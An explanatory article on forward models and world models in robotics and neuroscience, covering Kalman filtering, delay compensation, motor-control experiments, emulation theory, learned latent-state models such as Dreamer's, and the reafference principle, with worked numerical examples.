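# Forward models and world models in embodied perception and control

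## What a forward model is

A forward model takes an agent's current situation and a possible action, and predicts the situation or sensory input that should come next. Someone who jerks an empty milk carton into the air because they thought it was full has felt such a prediction go wrong. The term comes from control engineering and the study of human movement, where researchers use forward models to explain how people move quickly and accurately even though signals from the eyes and limbs reach the brain late. In artificial intelligence, the same kind of model lets a robot or game-playing program compare several actions before taking one.

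Forward models also come up in debates about consciousness. Some theories tie consciousness to embodiment, and on some accounts of embodiment an agent needs a model of how its own actions change what it senses. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether a system has a forward model, what the system uses it for, and whether that use is evidence of experience. A warehouse robot might use a forward model to steer around a shelf, but knowing this would not settle whether the robot experiences anything.

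### The sensorimotor loop

An agent and its surroundings form a loop. The agent's sensors deliver an observation that reflects part of the state of the surroundings. The agent acts, the action changes that state, and the sensors deliver a new observation. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) define an embodied system as an autonomous system that receives inputs from an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Under their definition, the body can be physical or simulated. They add that the loop always involves delays in both perception and movement, and that effective systems cope with them by predicting.

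An observation usually contains less information than the state. Engineers use "state" to mean a set of quantities that, together with the next action, is enough to determine what happens next. For an arm, these could be the angles of the joints and the speeds at which they turn. A single photograph shows the angles but not the speeds, so the same photograph could show an arm that is rising or one that is falling. Similarly, a cup that has rolled behind a box is hidden from a robot's camera, but the robot will still knock the cup over if it pushes the box. An agent that responded only to its latest observation would have to respond identically to different states that produce the same observation.

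The agent therefore needs an internal state, a record carried from one moment to the next that combines earlier observations and actions into an estimate of the current situation. In many learned systems this is a latent state, a compact vector of numbers that represents the situation in place of raw images or sensor readings. If the internal state is good, knowing more about the past would not improve the agent's prediction of what comes next.

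An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations, or the internal state built from them, into actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the agent also receives a reward at each step. This is a single number, such as +1 for delivering a parcel or −1 for a collision, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. A model-free agent adjusts its policy directly from the rewards that followed its past actions. A model-based agent also learns an explicit model of what its actions lead to and uses the model's predictions to choose actions or improve its policy.

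Model-free and model-based robots respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose a delivery robot has learned a route and someone blocks the corridor. A model-free robot has to run into the obstacle, perhaps many times, before its policy shifts. A model-based robot can mark the corridor as blocked in its model and compute another route at once, provided the model is right about the other corridors. If the model's predictions are false, the resulting plan can be worse than acting from habit.

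### Forward and inverse models

Write s for the present state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. A forward model is then a function

s′ = f(s, a).

A second function, o = g(s), gives the observation o that the sensors should deliver in state s. Applying g to the predicted next state f(s, a) gives the expected next observation, g(f(s, a)), so the two functions together predict sensory feedback from action. Motor control researchers sometimes call f the forward dynamic model and g the forward output model. In an animal, the action input would be an internal copy of the motor command, which physiologists call an efference copy.

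An inverse model runs the other way. It takes the present state and a desired next state, and it returns the action that would bring the change about:

a = h(s, s′).

An inverse model maps a desired state to an action, so a controller can use it to turn goals directly into commands. It is also harder to learn than a forward model. A given action in a given state has one outcome (or one spread of outcomes, if chance plays a part), but a desired outcome may be reachable by several actions or by none. For example, a person can bring a hand to a point on a table with the elbow high or low. A network that learns from examples of both will tend to average them, and the average of two correct arm postures may put the hand in the wrong place.

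Real forward models are rarely exact, so researchers mostly write them as probability distributions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, gives the one-step form as a distribution over what comes next, given the current observation and action. The prediction may be an observation, such as a camera image, a depth image or a cloud of points in space. It may also be a state, such as a latent vector, the paths of some tracked points, a set of true-or-false facts about the scene, or physical quantities like positions, masses and friction. One reason to predict states is that a model predicting images must account for lighting and texture that may be irrelevant to the task. The function f can be a neural network, but it can also be a physics simulator that an engineer has tuned to match a real table and gripper.

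The idea behind forward models goes back at least to *The Nature of Explanation*, in which the Cambridge psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by modelling. He split prediction into three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. Someone designing a bridge can learn in this way whether it will bear a train without building it. By a "model" Craik meant a physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, though he stressed that it need not look like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide. He also accepted that every model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

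Craik also wrote that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", and so try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. The tide predictor takes no actions as input, because nothing a harbour master does will move the tide. By adding the organism's own actions to the model, Craik described a forward model, although he did not call it one.

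### Learning from prediction error

Training a forward model requires no human labels, because the next observation is the correct answer. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, then acts and observes the outcome. The learning procedure uses the difference between the outcome and the prediction, called the prediction error, to adjust the model. Engineers have long done something similar in system identification, which means fitting a model to a machine's recorded inputs and outputs.

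A small cart on a track shows how this works. Let the state s be the cart's position in metres and the action a the distance that the controller commands. The cart's wheels slip, so it really moves only 0.8 m for every metre commanded. The forward model has the form

s′ = s + b × a,

where b, the gain, is the one number to be learned. It starts at 1.0, the value for wheels that do not slip. The controller commands 0.5 m. The model predicts a movement of 0.5 m, the cart moves 0.4 m, and the error is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The learning rule adds the error times the command to the gain:

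new b = b + (error × command) = 1.0 + (−0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

Repeating the same command gives the following series.

| Trial | Gain before | Predicted movement (m) | Actual movement (m) | Error (m) | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.4 | −0.075 | 0.9125 |
| 3 | 0.9125 | 0.4563 | 0.4 | −0.0563 | 0.8844 |

Each trial removes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the gain approaches 0.8 and is about 0.81 after ten trials. The rule is gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of one. Gradient descent is also the standard way to train neural networks. Multiplying by the command makes the correction larger when the command is larger, because the same error in the gain then causes a larger error in the prediction. A command of zero gives no information about the gain, because the cart stays put whatever b is. A very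 large command would make the correction overshoot, so practical systems take smaller steps. Smaller steps also keep a single unusual outcome, such as one caused by a patch of oil on the track, from changing the model too much.

Once the gain is right, rearranging the forward model gives the inverse model, a = (s′ − s)/b. To move the cart 0.4 m, the controller should command 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 m. With the original gain of 1.0, it would have commanded 0.4 m and the cart would have moved only 0.32 m. An arm with many joints may have no formula for its inverse model, and this difficulty made forward models important in machine learning around 1990.

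A coach can tell a novice that the ball landed half a metre short, but not by how much each muscle command was wrong. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, showed how ordinary supervised learning could still work when an unknown system lies between the actions and the desired outcomes. In 1992 they set out the approach in full as learning with a "distal teacher". The distal quantities are those in which people state the task, such as where the ball lands, and the proximal ones are the commands the controller issues. The agent first learns a forward model that predicts outcomes from commands. The learning procedure then sends the outcome error backwards through the model to convert it into a command error.

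For the cart, the controller converts the outcome error into a command correction by multiplying it by the learned gain. Suppose the goal is 0.4 m, the controller commands 0.4 m, and the cart stops at 0.32 m, short by 0.08 m. With a learned gain of 0.95, the correction is 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 m, so the next command is 0.476 m and the cart moves about 0.38 m. The controller improves even though the gain is still wrong, and further corrections bring it to the right command of 0.5 m. This works because the outcome error comes from the real cart, and the model supplies only the direction and rough size of the change. A forward model can therefore be useful for training well before it is accurate, but a plan that relies only on the model's predictions has no real outcome to correct its errors.

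Jordan and Jacobs tried a harder problem in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, a 1989 conference paper. Their controller had to keep a hinged pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. The only teaching signal was failure, which occurred when the pole passed a critical angle or the cart reached the end of its track. Their forward model was a network that took the state and the push as input and estimated the inverse of the time left until failure. Its target was 1 at the step of failure, 1/2 one step before, 1/3 the step before that, and 0 for a pole that would never fall. They adjusted the controller's weights to lower this output. Of 20 simulations from random starting weights, 18 produced a controller that balanced the pole, and two got stuck. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, since only 15 of 10,000 weight settings on a grid around the solutions could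 balance the pole.

Jordan and Jacobs acknowledged that this was a broader notion of forward model. The time until failure depends on the controller's later behavior as well as on the cart, so the model had to keep changing as the controller improved. In today's terms, their network is closer to an estimate of long-run success than to a prediction of the next state, and it does not meet the strict definition above.

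Jordan and Jacobs also reported a difficulty that affects strict forward models just as much. The push in their system was a function of the state, so the network could have predicted failure well from the state alone, with arbitrary weights on the push. Its output would then have been no guide to how to change the push. In practice training tended to give sensible weights, and they encouraged this by using a learning rate of 0.9 on the connections from the push and 0.3 on those from the state. More generally, if an agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, we cannot use its record to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the circumstances. Accurate prediction is then weak evidence that a model represents what actions do. A better test is to hold the state fixed, vary the action, and check whether the prediction changes as the real outcome does.

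### Four hard cases

The same check distinguishes forward models from several similar things. A simple thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It senses, acts, and senses the result of its action, so it closes the loop, but it contains only a policy. Nothing in it takes "heating on" as a possible action and returns a predicted temperature. This is consistent with the good regulator theorem of 1970, a result in cybernetics which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem uses "model" in a weak sense, requiring that the regulator's responses correspond to the states of the system. A fixed rule from readings to responses can meet that requirement without predicting anything. A thermostat would have a tiny forward model if it learned how many degrees an hour of heating adds and used that to light the boiler early.

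Given a few frames of a car nearing a junction, a video generator may predict convincing frames of the car turning left. Without an action input, though, it can only generate a likely future and cannot show what would happen if the car steered right. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that generating plausible future video does not by itself make a system a world model in their sense, because a robot needs to predict how its own actions would change the future.

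The boundary is less clear when the input is text. Hou and colleagues count a language instruction as a high-level action, and Zhang and colleagues also place language at the abstract end of a scale of action inputs that begins with joint commands. But an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" already describes the outcome. A system that responds with a video of the cup arriving on the shelf has shown the goal, but the video gives little information about whether any movement available to the robot would achieve it. It seems better to count such a system as a forward model only when the instruction names something the agent can carry out, such as a practised skill, and when the prediction allows for failure. Zhang and colleagues describe another intermediate kind of model, which uses unlabelled video to infer "latent actions", compact codes that account for the change from one frame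 to the next. Such a model takes these codes as its action input, but it cannot predict the consequences of a robot's commands until someone links the codes to those commands.

Policies that only imitate are easy to mistake for forward models, because their designers also speak of prediction. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In imitation learning, engineers train such a network on recordings of expert demonstrations until it reproduces what the expert did. The network predicts the next action, whereas a forward model takes an action as input and predicts what the world will do in response. Hou and colleagues report a growing body of work that traces some weaknesses of purely reactive policies, such as trouble with long tasks and accumulating errors, to the lack of explicit prediction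 of consequences. An imitation-trained network may still form something like a forward model internally, but its design gives no reason to assume so, and anyone who claims it has must show it by examining the network.

AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat a leading professional Go player in 2016, is the reverse case. It included a network that had learned to imitate the moves of human experts, but it also played out continuations on an internal board when choosing a move. The rules of Go gave the exact next position for each position and legal move, so they served as a forward model, s′ = f(s, a). The programmers supplied these rules, which shows that a forward model need not be learned from experience. AlphaGo had no body whose movements the model could describe, so it is an example of agency without embodiment.

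### The senses of "world model"

Much of the recent literature uses the term "world model" instead, for which *World Models* (2026), a broad survey, found no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term still refers fairly precisely to a learned model of state transitions, coupled with a reward predictor, that an agent can use to plan. But people now also apply it to video generators that do not represent actions, to whatever language models may represent about causes, and to simulators in medicine and climate science. The survey recommends distinguishing predictive world models, which forecast future states from actions and support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but do not necessarily allow control.

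Definitions of world models differ most in how they treat action. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, contrasts several definitions. NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn the dynamics of an environment and generate videos of it. Hafner and his co-workers, who build reinforcement learning agents, make prediction from actions a core feature and prefer to predict latent states rather than raw images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model, built with limited computing resources, of how the physical world passes from one state to the next. This definition does not mention action, and it would nearly include Kelvin's tide-predicting machine.

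Other uses of "world model" are even less tied to control. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a definition of a world model as a persistent, updatable internal representation of some set of entities, much like records of what exists and where. It also describes computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would not act on the world. The Scientist AI's world model would assign probabilities to theories and answer questions about the effects of actions recommended by other AI systems, which it would take as input. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes physical world models, which capture external dynamics under physical law independently of any agent's experience, from mental ones.

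A world model is a learned model of how an agent's surroundings change. It is also a forward model only if it takes the agent's own actions as input, which matters for questions about embodiment. A passive video predictor can therefore be a world model without being a forward model. AlphaGo's rules are a forward model but not a world model, because they were not learned. Zhang and colleagues define the "world" more broadly, so that it includes the robot itself. This is convenient for engineering, because what a gripper does to a cup depends on both the robot and its surroundings, but it hides the difference between the two, which also matters for claims about embodiment. The cart's gain of 0.8, for example, combines the effects of the wheels and the track, so nobody could tell from it alone whether worn tyres or a wet floor caused the slip. A forward model can predict well without separating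 the agent's body from its surroundings, but a self-model has to represent the body, such as its shape, position or movement, as distinct from them.

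## Estimating the present state from prediction and sensation

Sensor readings arrive late, so an agent that acts on the latest one is responding to a past state. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates of 100 to 300 milliseconds for the delay in using vision to correct a movement. A hand moving at 50 cm per second travels 5 to 15 cm in that time. Sensors are also noisy, and many do not measure the quantity the controller needs. Muscle spindles, for example, send a signal that mixes a muscle's length with how fast that length is changing, and the brain has to work out the angle of the elbow from such signals.

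Delay can make a controller unstable as well as inaccurate. Suppose a cart whose wheels do not slip starts one metre from its target, and its controller always commands the whole remaining distance using position readings that arrive one step late. The first command takes the cart to the target, but the next reading still shows it at the start, so the controller commands another metre and the cart overshoots to 2 m from the start. The controller later sends it back to 0 m, and the cart keeps swinging between the two positions indefinitely. Smaller commands would reduce the swing but slow the cart.

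A better remedy is to subtract the command already sent from the distance seen. The second command is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the cart stays on the target. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) gives the general rule for a simple system in which the next state is A times the present state plus the command. The optimal command is −A² times the late reading, minus A times the previous command. With A = 1 and distances measured from the target, this is the cart's rule. The second term is internal feedback, a signal from the controller's output back into the controller. In simulation, a controller with internal feedback far outperformed one without it.

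### Predict, compare, correct

The cart's rule handles delay but not noise. The standard tool for noise is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It combines a forward model's prediction with a sensor reading and weights each by its reliability. A smaller variance, or average squared error, means a more reliable prediction or reading.

Take the cart with slipping wheels again. The forward model predicts that it is now at 0.40 m, with a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 m. A range sensor reads 0.50 m, with a variance of 0.01 and a typical error of 0.1 m. The reading exceeds the prediction by 0.10 m. The filter corrects the prediction by a fraction of this difference, the Kalman gain:

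gain = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

estimate = 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.48 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 0.04 = 0.008.

This gain is unrelated to the 0.8 m that the cart moves per metre commanded. The estimate lies closer to the sensor reading than to the prediction because the sensor is more reliable. The estimate's variance is still lower than the sensor's 0.01, because even a rather poor prediction adds information as long as its errors are independent of the sensor's.

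The next prediction starts from this estimate. Suppose the controller commands 0.5 m, which should move the cart 0.4 m, and unpredictable slipping adds 0.002 to the variance at each step. Two more cycles might go as follows.

| Step | Predicted position (m) | Variance of prediction | Reading (m) | Kalman gain | Estimate (m) | Variance of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.008 |
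| 2 | 0.88 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.315 | 0.007 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.301 | 0.004 |

Better estimates lead to better predictions at the next step, so the gain falls until it settles at about 0.36. None of the variances depends on the sensor's readings, so an engineer could calculate every gain before the cart moved.

In general, the state contains several quantities, and the filter uses f to predict the state and g to predict the sensor reading. It can then estimate quantities that no sensor measures. For example, if a cart is repeatedly measured further along than predicted, the filter raises its estimates of both speed and position.

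In *The emulation theory of representation*, the philosopher Grush (2004) compares the procedure to navigation at sea. A crew projects the ship's position from the last fix, the engine speed and the rudder angle, then adjusts it using the bearings of landmarks or stars. When the bearings are poor and there are no unpredictable currents, the crew should rely mostly on the projection, which corresponds to a low gain. When the currents are strong and the bearings are good, the gain should be high. A gain of zero amounts to dead reckoning, in which nothing corrects the projection, and a gain of one amounts to ordinary feedback control.

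The Kalman filter gives the lowest possible mean squared error when f and g are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the filter has the right variances. These are strong conditions. A forward model with a consistent bias passes some of that bias on to the estimate because the readings correct only part of each error.

### Late readings

The filter needs one more step if the readings are late. Suppose the reading of 0.50 m describes where the cart was three steps ago, and that the controller has since commanded 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 m. The filter first estimates the old position, 0.48 m. It then applies the forward model to each command in turn:

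0.48 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.48 m.

Each step adds 0.002 to the variance, which rises from 0.008 to 0.014. The estimate is of the cart's current position, even though the reading is three steps old. It depends more on the forward model than before, because no readings are available yet for the last three steps. If the model left out the slipping, the estimate would be 1.73 m, and the error would grow with the delay.

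In 1957 Otto Smith devised an earlier version, now known as the Smith predictor, for industrial machines with long delays. It runs a model of the machine without the delay and delays a copy of the model's output by as long as the real readings take to arrive. In the example, the model's predicted position for the cart was 0.40 m three steps ago and is 1.40 m now. The delayed reading is 0.10 m higher than the delayed prediction, so the Smith predictor adds 0.10 m to the current prediction and gets 1.50 m. The Kalman version gave 1.48 m because it treated a fifth of the discrepancy as sensor noise.

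### Judging the position of an unseen hand

To test whether people do something similar, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, asked eight men to judge where their hand was after moving it in the dark. Each man gripped a handle that could slide only along a straight line in front of him. A light showed him his arm for two seconds, then went out, and he moved his hand slowly left or right until he heard a tone. With his other hand he used a trackball to move a cursor to where he thought his thumb was. The tone came at distances spread evenly between 0 and 30 cm, and each man did 300 trials. On some trials motors pushed the hand along or held it back with a small constant force. Their conference paper on the same experiment, *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, gives this force as 0.3 newtons.

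The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average overestimate grew to 0.9 cm for movements lasting one second, then slowly shrank for longer ones. The variance of their judgments also rose during the first second, then levelled off at about 2 cm². The assisting force increased the overestimate and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance significantly.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three ways the brain might estimate the position. With dead reckoning from motor commands alone, the bias and variance would grow without end. An estimate from the sense of limb position alone could not explain how the forces changed the bias. A Kalman filter reproduced the whole pattern, provided its forward model overestimated the effect of force. When the light goes out, the estimate is accurate, so the filter weights the forward model most heavily and the model's overestimate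 accumulates. As uncertainty grows over about a second, the filter gives more weight to feedback from the muscles and joints, which reduces the bias.

This is good evidence that people combine prediction with sensation, but the model's fit is less impressive than it may sound. The researchers built in the exaggerated force because people were known to overestimate such distances, and they chose the damping and noise values by trial and error to match the data qualitatively. They reported, however, that the variance rose and levelled off in every simulation they ran. Their filter also receives the external force as an input alongside the motor command. The brain has no efference copy of a push from an external motor, so it would have to sense that force. The effect of the forces on the bias therefore does not show that the brain predicts from copies of its own commands.

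The filter also predicted that bias and variance should keep growing in patients without any sense of limb position, and that patients who had lost the forward model should underestimate the distance moved. The researchers suggested testing the second prediction in people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that many physiologists regard as the likely site of the forward model.

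### Disrupting the cerebellum during a reach

Miall and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation to disturb the cerebellum in healthy people. In this method, a coil held against the head delivers brief magnetic pulses that interfere with the brain tissue beneath. A participant saw a target, lifted the right index finger from a key and moved it steadily to the right while goggles blocked all vision. After 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a sound signaled the participant to reach quickly for the remembered target, up and to the left. On a random half of the trials, the researchers delivered three pulses to the right side of the cerebellum between the sound and the start of the reach.

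To reach accurately here, participants need to know where their moving hand is now. If the pulses prevented the brain from updating its estimate, participants would plan the reach from a point further left, where the hand had been, and start in the wrong direction. In 32 participants, the pulses turned the start of the reach clockwise by an average of 5.13 degrees, as this explanation predicts. In another 13 people, whose hands were moving left when the sound came, the pulses turned it counterclockwise by 2.84 degrees. When the hand was still, the deviation did not differ significantly from that in the control conditions.

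The researchers then calculated how old the brain's information would have to be to produce these errors. The reaches matched plans made from a point about 4 cm behind the real hand, where it had been 138 milliseconds earlier. For the people moving left, the figure was 134 milliseconds. Both are within the range of ordinary sensory delays, which suggests that participants relied on uncorrected information, though their estimate of the hand's position might instead have briefly stopped updating.

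Several other explanations were possible. The pulses are loud and uncomfortable, and they shortened the reaction time by 93 milliseconds, so the hand had travelled less far when the reach began, which might have changed the reach's direction. But startling people with noise shortened the reaction time by about 85 milliseconds without changing the direction. If the pulses had made participants misremember the target or had disrupted an inverse model, reaches from a stationary hand should have been wrong too, and they were not. The effects on the final position were weaker evidence, because cerebellar pulses added 1.71 cm to the error, but pulses at other sites and startling sounds also added between 1.07 and 1.23 cm.

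The reversal with the direction of movement is hard to explain unless the cerebellum helps to compensate for delay, but which signals it uses to do so is less clear. Because the hand was moving steadily, the brain could have located it about as well by extrapolating from its last sensed position and velocity as by using efference copies. Miall and colleagues assume that the cerebellum predicts from outgoing commands, which fits the anatomy, since the cerebellum receives copies of those commands. An experiment that changed the command just before the pulses, too late for the senses to register the result, would test the assumption more directly.

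### Emulators and their critics

Grush made the Kalman filter the basis of a general theory of how the brain represents things. While a person moves, efference copies drive a forward model of the body, which he calls an emulator, in parallel with the body itself, and sensation corrects its predictions. The brain can also run the emulator on its own by keeping motor commands from reaching the muscles and setting the Kalman gain to zero, so that the senses no longer correct the predictions. On this theory, the result is motor imagery, the experience of imagining a movement. Similar emulators of the surroundings would produce visual imagery.

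On the main rival account, imagining a movement is just activity in the brain's motor areas without any movement. Grush objects that a motor plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas imagery resembles the feedback that a movement would produce, so something has to convert the one into the other. He compares his own account to a pilot in a flight simulator, and the rival account to a pilot who waves her hands and feet about while connected to nothing. Brain scans that show active motor areas during imagery don't favor either account, since both predict that activity.

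Some people who have lost an arm can move the phantom limb at will, while others feel that it is paralysed. Those with paralysed phantoms had often spent time with a paralysed arm before the amputation. Grush suggests that their emulators had learned from experience that commands to the arm change nothing, and that no later feedback corrected this. His explanation follows from learning by prediction error. However, the link between earlier paralysis and a paralysed phantom has exceptions, and Grush's source for it was a personal communication from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran.

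His evidence for motor control comes largely from the experiment with the unseen hand. He attributes the early growth of the bias to a lack of feedback at the start of the movement, whereas in Wolpert and colleagues' filter feedback is available throughout but has little weight at first because the person has just seen the hand. Their reading seems better, because a sensory delay of one or two tenths of a second is too short to explain a bias that grows for a full second.

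Other researchers doubt the control-theory approach itself. *Computational ideas developed within the control theory have limited relevance to control* (2004), a commentary on Grush's article, argues that the theory runs into problems with realistic muscles and reflexes. Reflexes that hold a posture against a push should also resist voluntary movement away from it, and the commentary argues that emulators do not solve this problem. Latash (2010), in *Two Archetypes of Motor Control Research*, contrasts an approach based on physics and physiology with one that applies methods developed for inanimate machines to the human body. He places the equilibrium-point hypothesis in the first category. This hypothesis holds that the brain sets the muscle lengths at which reflexes start to act, the muscles pull the limb like springs towards the posture where the forces balance, and the brain moves the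 limb by shifting that posture. Stojanov and Bickhard (2004) raise narrower objections, including a possible empirical counterexample and doubts about the choice of Kalman filters.

In his reply, *Further explorations of the empirical and theoretical aspects of the emulation theory* (2004), Grush calls equilibrium-point models irrelevant to the theory. This seems right for the experiment in the dark, where the men had to report a position, because the springlike behavior of muscles cannot explain how they judged it. It is less obviously right for reaching. If the brain only had to set a new balance point, the muscles would carry the hand there from any starting position, and the brain would not need to estimate that position. Outdated information about the hand should then not skew the initial direction of a reach, but it apparently did when the pulses disturbed the cerebellum.

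The data are still consistent with the brain estimating the present state, or at least correcting for delay, without an explicit forward model. The cart's rule with internal feedback compensates perfectly for a late reading using two fixed multipliers, but no part of it can take a hypothetical command and return a predicted position. We could not tell from accurate reaching alone whether a brain works this way or has an emulator. Stronger evidence for an emulator would be that people can predict the results of commands they do not carry out, as Grush claims they do in imagery.

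### Learning to estimate from late signals

In an artificial agent one can inspect the model and see what it does. Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules*, built a simulated neural network called Bio-OFC that learns a forward model from delayed, noisy input. If a is the action, y the reading, x̂ the estimated state and τ the delay in time steps, its update is

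x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B a(t) + L [y(t+1−τ) − C x̂(t+1−τ)].

The terms with A and B are the forward model, C predicts the reading, and L acts as the Kalman gain. As in the Smith predictor, the network compares a delayed reading with an equally delayed estimate and applies the correction to the present estimate. It does not recompute every state since the reading was taken. Doing so would be more accurate but would require a circuit that the researchers consider implausible in a brain.

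The prediction error in the brackets also drives the learning of all four matrices, so nobody has to supply the noise variances. When the researchers changed the sensor noise during a test, some elements of the gain adapted slowly, but the prediction error soon came close to the best achievable. The policy learns separately by policy gradient, a method that adds small random variations to the actions and strengthens those that precede lower costs. These variations also make the actions less predictable from the state, which helps with the difficulty that Jordan and Jacobs met.

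Bio-OFC uses its forward model only to estimate the present state, and a model-free policy chooses actions from that estimate. In a simple task, pushing a mass to a target, it performed nearly as well as an optimal controller that had been given the true dynamics. A policy that acted directly on the raw readings did worse, even without any delay, because it could not filter out the noise. When the readings were delayed, it also could not compensate for the delay.

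In a second task, the network made reaching movements with a 50-millisecond delay while a simulated machine pushed the hand off course. It adapted much as people did in a well-known 1994 experiment. When Friedrich and colleagues switched off learning in the policy, the adaptation was virtually unchanged, so nearly all of the improvement came from a better estimate of the state. In the third task, a simulated insect had to fly to a target in wind with a sensory delay of 100 milliseconds. When trained by policy gradient alone, it overshot and had to turn back, but with Bio-OFC it flew almost straight to the target. The method works only if the dynamics are roughly linear and the network is given the length of the delay.

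### The recurrent state-space model

Camera images do not depend linearly on anything a robot needs to know, so agents that learn from images need a more flexible filter. Danijar Hafner and his co-workers introduced an influential one, the recurrent state-space model, in an agent called PlaNet in 2019. They kept it in PlaNet's successor Dreamer, which uses the model's predictions to train a policy. The latent state at time t has two parts: h, which the network computes exactly, and z, which it draws at random from a learned distribution. With o for the observation, the equations are

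recurrent state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

prior: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". The recurrent state h takes in the last action and carries information from all earlier steps, such as where a cup was before it rolled behind a box. The prior is the model's prediction of z before the new image arrives. The posterior is that prediction corrected using the image, and it feeds into the next recurrent state. When no image is available, the model can use the prior instead of the posterior.

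This is the cycle of a Kalman filter, and training encourages the prior and posterior to play the same roles. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction of the image and prediction of the reward from h and z. It also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures how much the image changed the prediction. In the cart's first step, sensation changed a prediction of 0.40 m with variance 0.04 into an estimate of 0.48 m with variance 0.008, a divergence of about 0.48. A better prediction, 0.47 m with variance 0.01, would have given a divergence of only 0.11 for the same reading. The penalty therefore trains the prior to predict what the image will show. It also discourages the posterior from encoding details of the image that the model could not have predicted, unless they help with reconstruction or reward prediction.

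Unlike a Kalman filter, the recurrent state-space model has no explicit gain and never subtracts a predicted image from the real one. A network receives h and the image and outputs the posterior directly, so the weighting of prediction against sensation is learned and not guaranteed to be optimal. This is more flexible, because a dark or blurred image can leave the posterior wider than a clear one, whereas a Kalman filter's variances do not depend on the readings. A Kalman filter also passes its whole estimate, including the uncertainty, to the next step, while this model passes on a single random draw. Estimating the uncertainty of its predictions several steps ahead therefore requires running it many times and comparing the results.

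The meaning of the state also differs. An engineer setting up a Kalman filter usually decides that one number is a position and another a speed. The numbers in h and z represent whatever helped reduce the training error, and nothing assigns any of them to the robot's arm or the cup. The standard model also doesn't handle delayed sensor readings. In the simulated tasks on which PlaNet and Dreamer were developed, the simulator waits while the agent computes, and each image shows the present. On a machine with delays, someone would have to add steps to bring an old estimate up to date.

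Accurate filtering can hide a bad forward model in either kind of system. Suppose the cart's prediction is 20 cm off, with a variance of 0.04, and the sensor's variance is 0.0001. The gain is 0.9975, so the prediction's error shifts the estimate by half a millimetre. An agent that sees a clear image at every step may likewise track its surroundings well while predicting them poorly. Withholding the images and running the model on its own predictions reveals the fault.

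## Separating self-caused from external change

A Kalman filter uses the gap between predicted and actual sensation to correct an estimate. An agent can also use that gap to work out whether its own movement caused a change in its sensations. When someone looks from left to right, the image of the room sweeps across the retina. The eye's receptors would respond in much the same way if the room turned and the eyes stayed still. Physiologists use "reafference" for sensory change caused by an animal's own movement and "exafference" for sensory change with any other cause.

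### Copy, predict, subtract

In 1950 the German physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the reafference principle to explain how the brain separates self-caused from external changes in sensory input. When the motor centres send a command to the muscles, they also send an efference copy to the sensory centres. The brain uses this copy to predict how the movement will change its sensory input, subtracts the prediction from the actual input and attributes the remainder to the world. In the same year the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently reached a similar idea and called the internal signal a corollary discharge. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains that this term now covers any motor signal that influences sensory processing, including one that merely dampens a sense for a moment.

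Suppose a robot turns its camera 5 degrees to the right. Its forward model predicts that a still scene will shift 5 degrees to the left across the image. If a trolley shifts 7 degrees to the left, subtracting the predicted 5 degrees leaves 2, so the trolley itself has moved 2 degrees to the left.

The remainder is only as accurate as the forward model. If the model had wrongly predicted a shift of 4 degrees, the robot would have attributed 3 degrees to the trolley. A robot that is still learning must therefore decide whether a remainder comes from the world or from an error in its model. Repeating the turn many times helps. A wrong gain causes an error in the same direction at every right turn, but trolleys pass in both directions regardless of how the camera moves, so their effects average out.

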